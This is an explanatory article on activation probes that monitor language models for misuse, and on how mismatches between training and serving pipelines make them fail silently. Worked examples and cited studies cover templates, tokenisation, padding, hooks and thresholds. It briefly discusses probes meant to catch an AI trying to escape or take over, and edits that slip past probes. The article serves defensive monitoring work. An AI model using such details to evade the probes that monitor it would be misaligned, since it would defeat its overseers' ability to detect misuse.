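# Activation probes: mismatch between training and deployment pipelines

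## What does an activation probe read, and what can differ between training and serving?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the vectors a language model computes internally while processing text. It outputs a score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful. AI developers use these probes to watch for misuse of their models.

Researchers usually train a probe on vectors extracted with research code from a fixed set of labelled texts, but in production the vectors come from a serving engine, the software that runs the model for users (vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples). A serving engine has to answer many people at once, quickly and cheaply, so it may prepare the text, run the model or output the vectors differently from the research code. Pipeline mismatch means any such difference in how the two systems produce and read the vectors.

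### From text to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. Each token's update also depends on the tokens before it, so changing one early token can alter the activation of every later one.

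A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Activations normally disappear once the next computation has used them. To keep one, a programmer attaches a hook, a piece of code that copies it during the forward pass (one run of tokens through the layers). The hook point is the exact place in the model where the hook copies the activation.

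The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant b:

score = w·x + b

With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.67. If that value exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the input. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the outputs are close to the labels on the example texts.

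A real text has many tokens and therefore many activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the standard mean-pooled version, which averages w·x over all n tokens of a text S:

f(S) = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The probe flags S when σ(f(S) + b) is greater than the threshold τ.

A probe's true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increases it. The two rates at the deployed threshold are the probe's operating point. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

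AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to what a deployed probe will catch. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The mean AUROC was above 0.91 on test datasets quite unlike the training data. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even at that rate, a busy service would get 10,000 false alarms for every million benign requests.

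### Why developers use probes as monitors

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the other common way to monitor a model, which is to give a second language model the monitoring task in plain words. Kramár and colleagues point out that this can double the cost of a request if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe instead reuses vectors that the first model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors. They assume that the activations require no extra computation, which is true, but someone still has to do the engineering work of getting the right vectors out of the serving engine.

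In 2025, Anthropic reported that, on held-out test sets, a method adding about one extra layer of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added roughly 25%. Reports about production followed in 2026. Google DeepMind says that it has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system whose first stage is a linear probe. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and roughly 1% added computation.

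In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse while Claude generates its responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the use of probes most explicitly. To prevent harmful cyber use, a probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. A miss by the probe is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm adds some computation, while a missed conversation never reaches the classifier.

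### One request, from text to alert

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to recover the password of an old router. Between the typed words and a possible alert lie these stages:

messages → chat template → tokens → forward pass → hook → choice and combination of tokens → standardisation → score → threshold

The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user". The chat template turns this list into one sequence with role markers and special tokens. Research code often applies the template to a single user message, or skips it and gives the model plain text. In a product, the same question may come after a long system prompt, tool descriptions and several earlier turns, and the serving engine may use a different version of the template.

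Tokenisation can also differ between training and serving. Researchers tend to cut texts off at a fixed length to save memory, and to pad short texts with filler tokens so that they fit into one batch. A serving engine typically packs requests together without padding, and its length limit is likely to differ. It may also add a start token that the template has already added, or omit one that the research code always included.

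In research, the model usually runs with the weights that the developer published, in 16-bit precision, on a general-purpose library that processes the whole text in a single pass. To save money, the served version may be quantised, meaning that it stores or computes its numbers with fewer bits. It may also run on different hardware with different low-level routines, in batches whose contents keep changing, and it may reuse stored results when a prompt begins with text it has already processed. Sometimes the served weights are also newer because the developer has fine-tuned the model since the probe was trained.

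A label such as "layer 31" doesn't fully specify where a hook reads activations. McKenzie and colleagues specify that they read the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, at layer 31 and before the layer norm, a step that rescales the vector. A serving engine may merge the addition to the residual stream and the next normalisation into one operation for speed. A hook on what looks like the same layer can then return a partial sum or a rescaled vector that still has the expected number of dimensions. Software packages also differ on whether they number the first layer 0 or 1.

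After the hook captures the activations, someone has to choose how to combine them across tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules, including the last token, the mean, the maximum and a learned weighted average. All of these are easy to compute on a complete, stored text. During live generation, the last token keeps changing, and a mean over the whole answer can't be computed until the answer is finished. Cunningham and colleagues built their probe for this situation. It produces a prediction at every token, and in training they average the raw scores over a sliding window of M consecutive tokens so that one token with an unusually high activation does not get the whole exchange flagged. A serving engine that returns only the prompt's activations, or only the answer's, would give such a probe a different stretch of text from the one it was trained on.

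Serving code can easily omit standardisation. Many training scripts shift and scale each component of the activation to get z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/s_i, where μ_i and s_i are that component's mean and standard deviation over the training set. The probe's weights w and constant b are then learned for z. The serving code must either standardise activations with the same μ and s or fold them into the probe, by using w_i/s_i as the weights and b − Σ w_i μ_i/s_i as the constant. Code that loads only w and b will apply them to raw activations, without the shift and scaling used in training.

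Less can go wrong in computing the score, which is one multiplication and a sum. A mismatch is still possible when a probe reads several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe joining the layers' activations end to end into one long vector, and the serving code has to join them in the same order as in training.

The last element is the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues choose on a validation set by minimising a weighted error in which false positives count most. A threshold chosen this way is fitted to the pipeline that produced the validation scores, so it gives a different operating point if served scores run slightly higher or lower. Comparing a new score with the threshold at each token also gives a probe hundreds of chances to raise an alert, instead of the one it gets from a single score per text.

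### Training-serving skew

Engineers who build recommendation systems and spam filters called this problem training-serving skew well before anyone applied probes to chatbots. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines it as a difference between performance during training and performance during serving. The guide lists three possible causes: the two pipelines handle data differently, the data change between training and serving, or there is a feedback loop between the model and the algorithm.

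*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist of 28 tests by Breck, Cai and colleagues, uses the term "skew" more narrowly, to mean that the training code and the serving code compute different values for the same feature (an input to a classifier). In one example, which fits probes very well, the training code is flexible and slow because people experiment with it, while engineers have heavily optimised the serving code for low latency. Breck, Cai and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and concluded that the check for this skew was "perhaps the most important and least implemented test" on their list, partly because it is difficult to build.

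A probe's features are the model's activations, so its feature code is everything that produces them: the entire language model, its template, tokeniser, low-level routines and hook. Whoever trained the probe may not control most of that. Breck and colleagues describe several teams at Google that took their features from a much larger upstream service and assumed that the upstream team would notice any problem. The researchers observe that the smaller team may have requirements that the larger team's checks do not cover. The same could easily happen with a probe. The people who run a serving engine test whether the model's answers are still good and fast, so a change at layer 31 that leaves the answers intact would pass those tests even if it broke the probe.

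Zinkevich says the best remedy is to log the features used at serving time and train on that log. If a team cannot do this for every example, he recommends doing it for a small fraction, to at least verify that training and serving agree. YouTube's home page switched to this method, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. He also advises using the same code in both pipelines wherever possible, which in his view rules out writing them in two programming languages.

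He says the same example should give exactly the same result in training and at serving, and that a discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error. Breck and colleagues likewise want feature values to be "perfectly identical". This standard works for click counts and table lookups but is probably too strict for activations, because a language model rounds its numbers at every step and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests share the batch. A probe's developers therefore have to choose a tolerance, and neither document specifies one for this case.

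### When the inputs change instead

A probe can also get worse in production when the two pipelines are identical, because users send inputs that the training set did not contain. Google makes a similar distinction in its course material on monitoring, where "feature skew" arises when the code that computes the features differs, and a shift in the distribution of the serving data counts as part of "schema skew".

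Let A_train(s) and A_serve(s) be the activations that the training and serving pipelines produce from the same conversation s. A pipeline mismatch means that A_train(s) and A_serve(s) differ. If they are equal and only the mix of conversations has changed, the inputs have changed instead. Kramár and colleagues describe probes that learned from short prompts and then failed on long ones. That failure comes from a change in inputs and would persist even if activations were extracted perfectly.

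Either problem can cause missed attacks or more false alarms, but the two need different repairs. Changed inputs call for new training data, though not necessarily much. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that as few as 32 labelled samples from the target setting improved them significantly. If the fault is instead a hook in the wrong place, running production conversations through the research code only produces more vectors from the research pipeline, and the probe learns nothing about the vectors it receives in deployment.

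A hidden system prompt is one borderline case. If a product puts one in front of every question, the model processes a different sequence of tokens even when the user's question exactly matches a training text. This counts as pipeline mismatch because the difference arises after the user presses "send" and the developer can reproduce it offline by adding the same system prompt to the training texts.

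## Why does a mismatched probe go wrong without an error?

A mismatched probe raises no error because the program can still compute a score from the wrong activation. The computation only requires an activation vector x with as many numbers as the probe's weight vector w. If w has 4,096 numbers and x has 5,120, the multiplication fails with an error. But a vector from the wrong layer, the wrong token or the wrong chat template usually has the right length, so the program computes w·x + b and compares the result to the threshold as usual.

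Even when the arithmetic fails, the program may keep running. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, in a 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above 65,504. The activations overflowed, and at three of the four layers studied, all the activations became NaN ("not a number"). A score computed from NaN is also NaN, and in standard computer arithmetic the comparison "NaN > threshold" is false, so a probe that doesn't check for NaN would pass every input.

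The mismatch doesn't show clearly in the probe's confidence either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on a model's last-token activations and then artificially distorted the activations. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a test set where guessing gives 50%, but mean confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. The sigmoid maps any score far from zero to a value near 0 or 1, whether or not the classification is correct.

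However, the distortion was much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes the noise as 2% of the activation's length, but 0.02 is the noise's standard deviation in each of 896 dimensions. The whole noise vector is therefore 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 times as long as the activation. A probe that fails under that much noise could still work after a 2% change.

### The change in score

Suppose the training pipeline produces the activation x for some text and the serving pipeline produces x + δ. The served score is

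w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

so the score changes by exactly w·δ, whatever x was. Take the weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) from the earlier example, where the score was 0.7. The change δ = (0.2, 0, 0) raises the score by 0.2, and δ = (0, 0, 0.2) lowers it by 0.4. The change δ = (0.4, 0, 0.2) is longer than both and has no effect at all, because its two contributions cancel.

The mismatch changes the probe's score by w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the probe's weight vector w and the activation's shift δ. The size of the shift therefore doesn't determine the change in score, because its direction also matters. For a probe that averages over tokens, the change is the dot product of w and the average δ. Averaging partly cancels errors that vary from token to token but leaves a constant error unchanged.

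Standardisation can magnify δ: an error of 0.1 in a component whose standard deviation was 0.01 in training counts as ten standard deviations.

### Random and systematic changes

Suppose w has length 1 and δ is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, δ's squared length is split equally among d perpendicular directions, one of which is w. The mean of (w·δ)² is therefore ‖δ‖²/d, and the typical change in score is ‖δ‖/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the length of δ.

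Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved a related result for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). In d dimensions, the random noise needed to change a label is longer than the smallest perturbation that can change it by a factor proportional to √d. High dimension therefore protects a linear probe well against random noise.

A pipeline mismatch can shift activations by a systematic δ, one with a component that is the same for every input. A serving pipeline that doesn't subtract the training mean produces such a shift, and one that always inserts an extra token may too. For a linear probe with weights w, the shared component of δ moves every score by the same amount in the same direction, so the effect doesn't average out, even over a million requests.

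A systematic δ can change the scores even when it is almost perpendicular to w. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on several datasets and measured how the average benign activation moved, in units of each component's standard deviation. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the shift had a length of 28.9 and a cosine of −0.001 with the probe direction. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the length was 51.2 and the cosine was 0.041, which is still almost perpendicular. For a w of length 1, the change in score is the length times the cosine, or about −0.04 for Alpaca and 2.1 for the safety dataset. The safety shift was less than twice as long as the Alpaca shift but moved the scores about 50 times as far.

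A probe may pick up more noise than the 1/√d estimate, which treats noise as equal in all directions. Khatri changed only the batch size or the numerical precision and found that the resulting noise was largest in roughly the directions where activations vary most (a rank correlation of 0.88). A probe is likely to use some of those directions. The noise did not move activations steadily one way as batch size increased. The distances between activations at batch sizes 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16 were all about equal, as they would be for independent random errors. A steady shift would have made the distance from 4 to 16 the sum of the other two.

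### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for benign inputs and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign inputs and about 95% of harmful ones. The table shows the effects of several changes if the threshold stays the same. The last column assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Change in the scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC | Accuracy |
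|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 | 99.0% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 0.998 | 90.8% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 75.0% | 0.998 | 99.9% |
| Random noise widens both groups to a standard deviation of 1.25 | 3.1% | 91.0% | 0.988 | 96.9% |
| The harmful mean falls from 4 to 3 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 0.983 | 99.0% |

A common shift of +1 produces nine times as many false alarms. A shift of −1 nearly eliminates them, but the probe then misses one in four harmful inputs instead of one in 20.

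AUROC is the same in the first three rows because it depends only on how pairs of scores rank. A harmful input that scores above a benign one still does after both scores shift by the same amount. Multiplying every score by 1.25 doesn't change AUROC either, but it raises the false-positive rate to 3.1% in this example.

Real model updates can produce the same pattern. The largest rise in false-positive rate that Shire and Kim measured was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058.

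Sahoo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this argument. They added the same vector to every activation, rescaled each activation to length 1, and saw AUROC fall to about 0.5. Adding the same vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. Rescaling can change the ranking, but should do so only slightly when the added vector is as short as theirs. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the result is weak evidence about what a common shift does.

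Noise that widens the two groups makes them overlap more, which lowers AUROC. The drop is easy to dismiss because it can be small. In the table, AUROC falls by 0.01 while the false-positive rate triples. Changes in spread also matter in practice. Shire and Kim compared 63 combinations of update and layer. Using the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, they could explain the change in false-positive rate after the fact to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the combinations, compared with 73% using the new mean alone.

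The third and fifth rows have the same true-positive rate, 75%, but need different repairs. When both means shift by −1, lowering the threshold to 1.326 restores the original true-positive and false-positive rates exactly. When only the harmful mean drops, to 3, the probe has lost part of its signal. The threshold still flags 1% of benign inputs, so lowering it would catch more harmful inputs but also cause more false alarms.

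*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated this difference on 1,200 artificial examples in 64 dimensions. Shifting every example by the same large amount reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing, but left AUROC at 0.8037. Shrinking the component that carried most of the signal to 0.3 of its size, with the others unchanged, reduced accuracy to 0.579 and AUROC to 0.670. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to weaker signals.

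To distinguish a shift in scores from a weakened signal, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same inputs. A pure shift gives a slope of 1 with a changed intercept, while a weakened signal gives a slope below 1. Varshney constructed these changes on purpose, so the experiment establishes what AUROC can and can't detect, but not how often serving pipelines cause either problem.

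### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy, shown in the last column of the table, is arguably misleading. When every score falls by 1, accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.9%, even though the probe misses 250 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million instead of 47. Accuracy rises because the probe also raises about 9,550 fewer false alarms. A probe that never flagged anything would also be 99.9% accurate, because so few of the requests are harmful.

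Accuracy on a balanced test set avoids that problem, but opposite changes cancel out. If one verdict goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, their study of language models before and after compression.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy, because the gains and losses cancel out. Of 1,707 evaluations of compressed models, 145 had exactly the same accuracy as the original model, but in half of those 145, more than 7% of the items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right.

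Something similar happens in models that output a score instead of text. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Quantising one of them made 60 of its 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better, so accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points although 4% of the decisions had changed. The paper notes that changed decisions aren't damage in themselves, but they were concentrated in the adversarial parts of the benchmark, where the rate reached 12% to 13%. If probes behave the same way, many of their unstable verdicts would be on inputs that an attacker designed to be hard to classify.

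Khatri found that the share of probe verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy, and that verdicts flipped about equally in both directions. The worked example suggests that this happens because an input can flip only if its score lies within |w·δ| of the threshold, and random noise pushes such inputs both ways. If the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, then out of a million benign requests, about 1,200 that used to pass are now flagged, and about 900 that used to be flagged now pass. The false-positive rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.03%, even though roughly a tenth of the flagged requests are different.

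### When the alerts stop

Reviewers soon notice a probe that flags too much, because they have to handle the false alarms, but a probe that flags too little leaves the same record as a day when nobody attempted misuse. If a monitor normally averages three alerts a day at random times, about one day in 20 will have none by chance (e^−3 ≈ 0.05), so a single silent day is weak evidence of a fault. Three silent days in a row would suggest a fault, since the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 8,000, but by then the probe may have missed three days of misuse.

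A mismatch is easier to notice when a monitor raises more alerts, but people can still misread it. In the worked example, a shift of −1 cuts alerts from about 10,900 per million requests to about 1,200, which anyone watching a chart would see. Because about 98% of the lost alerts were false, people could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the probe or a change in traffic.

The probe's misses go unnoticed because reviewers normally look only at what a monitor flags and have no reason to label the rest. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second classifier can't reveal the misses either, because it receives only the inputs that the first stage flags.

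## Does the probe see the same tokens?

Not necessarily. Even with identical weights and an identical hook, the training and serving pipelines can turn the same conversation into different tokens.

### One question as three token lists

*Agentic RL*, a guide to training models that use tools, prints the token numbers that a Qwen chat model's tokeniser and template produce for a short chat in which the user asks "What's 2+2?". From that list one can work out what a probe would receive if the code prepared the question in three different ways:

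| Preparation | Token numbers | What a last-token probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 | 30, the question mark |
| Chat template | 21 tokens of system prompt, then 151644, 872, 198, 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30, 151645, 198 | 198, the line break after the user's turn |
| Chat template plus the marker that opens the assistant's turn | the same 33 tokens, then 151644, 77091, 198 | 198, the line break after "assistant" |

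The special tokens 151644 and 151645 open and close a turn, 872 is "user", 77091 is "assistant" and 198 is a line break. The first 21 tokens are a system prompt that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". The template inserts this prompt by default, but code that feeds the model plain text leaves it out.

The last two lists both end in token 198, so a check that compares only the final token would find no difference. The activations still differ. At the line break after the user's turn, the model is predicting the special token that opens the next turn, while at the line break after "assistant" it is predicting the first word of its answer. A probe trained at one of these positions may well fail at the other.

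### What the template adds

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for the Transformers library, compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. They use entirely different markers for the user's turn, and both would perform "drastically worse" with the wrong markers. That warning is about the models' answers, but if the wrong markers make a model confuse who is speaking, its activations probably differ too.

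The same page recommends leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn when preparing text to fine-tune a language model, because it doesn't help there. Someone who follows this advice when training a probe on prompts gets the second list in the table, while the served model usually receives the third, because the library's text-generation tool adds the marker by default. But if the last message is from the assistant, the tool instead removes the token that would have ended it, so that the model continues the message. A last-token probe then reads the last word of an unfinished answer.

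A product's system prompt and tool definitions usually come before the user's message. For chat models, Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's tokens only. This excludes the system prompt's tokens from the average, but they still affect the activations at the tokens that follow. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same code produces different tokens on different days.

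Many tokenisers automatically put a special token at the start of a sequence, and many templates already include it. Code that applies the template to get a string and then tokenises that string can therefore add the token twice. Hugging Face warns about this and advises switching off the automatic tokens when tokenising the string. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr reports running into this bug and notes that the trainer in a fine-tuning library also switches the automatic tokens on. Switching them off everywhere is also a mistake, because plain text that doesn't go through a template then gets no start token.

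A doubled start token shifts every later token by one position. In many models, the first token's activation has a much larger norm than the others, so a probe that averages over all tokens can be sensitive to whether the average includes that token. Hugging Face says that duplicated tokens hurt the model's performance but gives no figure, and the effect on probes probably varies from model to model.

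Users can also type the text of a special token themselves. In *20th August 2024*, a post on his link blog, Willison (2024) gives an example from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokeniser turns the typed marker for the assistant's turn into the single control token 32001. With another setting, it produces six ordinary tokens. Willison is concerned about security, since untrusted text shouldn't be able to start a new turn. For a probe, two pipelines with different settings would produce different tokens mainly on messages from people trying to manipulate the model.

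Templates also change between versions. Shire and Kim note that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a default system block that Llama-3-8B-Instruct lacks, and that the default system text changed between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Two programs may also use different templates for the same weights. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* mentions that one Llama model can have several templates in vLLM but only one in Hugging Face's library. A new tokeniser is a bigger change. Version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens, and Shire and Kim excluded that update from their main results.

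### Padding and truncation

Suppose research code batches the seven-token question with a 33-token one and pads on the right. The short question then occupies positions 1 to 7, and padding fills positions 8 to 33. If the code takes the last position in each row, it reads the correct token for the long question but a padding token for the short one. The correct position in each row equals the number of real tokens in that row.

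This bug is easy to miss because it disappears when someone tests one text at a time, since a single text needs no padding. The probe may even train well, because a padding token at the end can attend to the real tokens before it, so its activation carries some information about the text. The probe learns to use that information, but the serving engine gives it the activation of a real token instead.

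With padding on the left, the last position always holds a real token, but the padding comes before the text and could affect it. The attention mask, which lists the positions that the model may attend to, has to exclude the padding. Position numbers should also start at the first real token. If the code pads seven tokens to a length of 128 and counts from the left, the text starts at position 121 instead of 0. Many current models encode only the distance between two tokens, so a constant offset should barely affect their activations, but it would change the activations of a model with a learned vector for each absolute position.

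A probe that averages over tokens needs the mask again when it takes the mean. Without it, 121 of the 128 vectors in the average, or 95%, would come from padding. Some developers pad with the model's end-of-text token, in which case code that identifies padding by its token number will also discard real end-of-text tokens.

Truncation can remove the tokens that a probe reads. If the research code cuts off the end of a long chat, the closing marker and the assistant's opening marker disappear, and a last-token probe reads whatever token is at the limit. Cutting off the beginning instead removes the start token and the system prompt. In the Qwen example, keeping only the first 20 tokens would leave only the default system prompt, so every question would produce the same activation. Real limits are higher, but the system prompts of real products are also much longer than Qwen's.

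Two published experiments used different positions as the "last token". Khatri fed plain text without a template to three models, padded it on the left to 128 tokens and read the last prompt token. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, read the final non-padding token of a chat-formatted prompt in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For "What's 2+2?", Khatri's probe would read the question mark, while Duan's would read one of the two line breaks in the table, depending on whether the prompt includes the assistant's opening marker. Both researchers kept the format constant while changing something else, so neither result applies to a probe trained in one of these formats and deployed in the other.

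### Text saved and tokenised again

A probe that monitors a model's answers often trains on stored conversations. The application has saved each answer as a string, and the research code tokenises that string again. The resulting tokens can differ from those that the model generated, a mismatch that the vLLM project calls retokenisation drift.

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), from the organisation behind SGLang, explains that the mismatch arises because a tokeniser always splits a given string the same way, while a model can generate the same string as different tokens. If the model generates "Hel" and then "lo", the saved text is "Hello", which the tokeniser encodes as one token. The training data then contain one activation where the live probe had two. In vLLM's example, the model generates "H" and "AVING", and the tokeniser later splits the same word into "HAV" and "ING".

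Even the text of a tool call can change. LMSYS describes a model that writes a command in JSON, a standard data format, with no spaces after colons and commas. The software parses the command into a data structure, and the template adds the spaces when it turns that structure back into text. According to vLLM, some parsers also correct invalid JSON. A probe meant to catch suspicious tool calls would therefore train on reformatted or corrected versions of them.

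Some chat templates drop parts of the conversation. The templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two families of reasoning models, delete the assistant's reasoning from before the last user message. The model had that reasoning in its context when it wrote its earlier answers. Running the stored conversation through the template later removes the reasoning, so the same words produce different activations.

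Another discrepancy in LMSYS's account affects last-token probes. Qwen3 stops generating at the token that ends its turn, but its chat template adds a line break after that token. A last-token probe trained on stored answers formatted with the template would read the line break, but on a live answer it would read the end-of-turn token.

Storing the token numbers together with the text avoids these problems. (Rounding can also lead the model to generate different tokens in two runs, but that is a separate problem, because here the model generated one sequence and the training code reconstructs another.)

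LMSYS and vLLM wrote about retokenisation because it disrupts reinforcement learning, in which a trainer updates a model based on the tokens the model generated. Neither reports how often tokens change in practice. In an informal account of one setup, He and Xie report that training a maths agent based on Qwen3-8B collapsed before step 50 when they didn't preserve the original tokens. The harm to a probe is probably much smaller, because a few wrong tokens in its training data don't feed back into the model.

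### What a change of format costs

Few studies test probes across prompt formats, and the closest ones either change something other than the template or change the template along with something else.

Shire and Kim come closest to testing templates. In three of their model updates, the formatted prompt changed along with the weights, and they didn't separate the two effects. The false-positive rate at the old threshold rose by a factor of 2.25 from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by a factor of only 1.03 from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It rose by a factor of 5.87 when OLMo-2, an open 7B model, went from a base model that received plain text to a fine-tuned one that received its chat template. In another experiment, the same base model and its final chat version both received plain text, and the rate still rose by a factor of 3.15. That experiment used a different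 dataset and averaging method, so the two OLMo-2 factors aren't directly comparable, but new weights alone can cause a large increase.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how much changing a few characters close to the token a probe reads affects the probe. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate malicious from benign messages, using 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. The probe read the final token of the user's turn. They then added ordinary typing mistakes to the test messages, such as a full stop in place of a question mark. These changed about 3.3 characters per message, mostly near the end.

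At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe's true-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. David and colleagues measured the 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate on the edited messages, so a new threshold wouldn't recover the loss. Which tokens the probe read mattered far more than its complexity. A small neural network reading the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points, while a linear probe that averaged over the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points.

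The edit's distance from the reading position explains much of this. Changing the final question mark to a full stop, one token before the reading position, rotated the activation there by 7.9 degrees. A typo ten tokens earlier rotated it by 4.7 degrees. The activations of two unrelated prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average. Adding or removing the assistant's opening marker is a more drastic change than any of these edits, because it moves the reading position itself. A different system prompt is further away but may not matter less, because it can change how the model interprets everything after it, while a typo leaves the meaning of a message intact.

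Probes can also fail when more text follows the relevant passage. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations and read the activations at the last token in two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with the falsehood, but very poorly once a further exchange followed it. Training on a short conversation format instead of bare statements didn't solve the problem.

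The real drop may be larger than their results suggest, because they subtracted the average activation separately for each format and topic. This removes any shift shared by all the examples in a format. A deployed monitor that receives one conversation at a time can't do this subtraction unless someone has computed the right average in advance.

Ending every conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved the results on longer conversations. Even an unrelated phrase about counting letters helped somewhat, so part of the benefit seems to come from always reading the probe in the same place after the same words. Similarly, David and colleagues appended about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe to read the end of that suffix, which reduced the loss caused by typing mistakes from 12 points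 to 0.6.

A fixed suffix also makes the probe less dependent on how the template ends. But both pipelines then have to add it. If the serving code omits it, the probe reads a position that never appeared in its training data.

### Training text that the model didn't write

Even when the templates and tokenisers are identical, the training text may come from a different source than the deployment text. Developers often train probes on answers that a person or another model wrote, or that they forced the model to produce. Such text is called "off-policy", as opposed to the "on-policy" text that the model generates on its own. This difference is in the inputs rather than the pipeline, but it can affect a probe as much as a pipeline mismatch can.

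Sometimes there is little alternative to training a probe on text that the model didn't choose to write. *testing few shot coup probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers probes that would detect an AI trying to escape or take over. Developers would probably stop using an AI before they had many natural examples of this behaviour, so the post proposes forcing a model to output something malicious and training on the resulting activations. It predicts limited success, because activations probably look different when the model makes the decision itself. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also used answers prepared in advance. Their probes detect that a conversation contains a falsehood, which is different from detecting that the model has decided to tell one.

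*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of training text. For each of seven reasoning models, probes predicted from the prompt and the model's reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful. The test always used the model's own output. The table shows AUROC, in percent, averaged over the seven models.

| Training text | Last token | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens |
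|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Dataset messages in the chat template | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Dataset messages inside a fixed question about harmfulness | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Dataset responses alone, inside the same kind of question | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |

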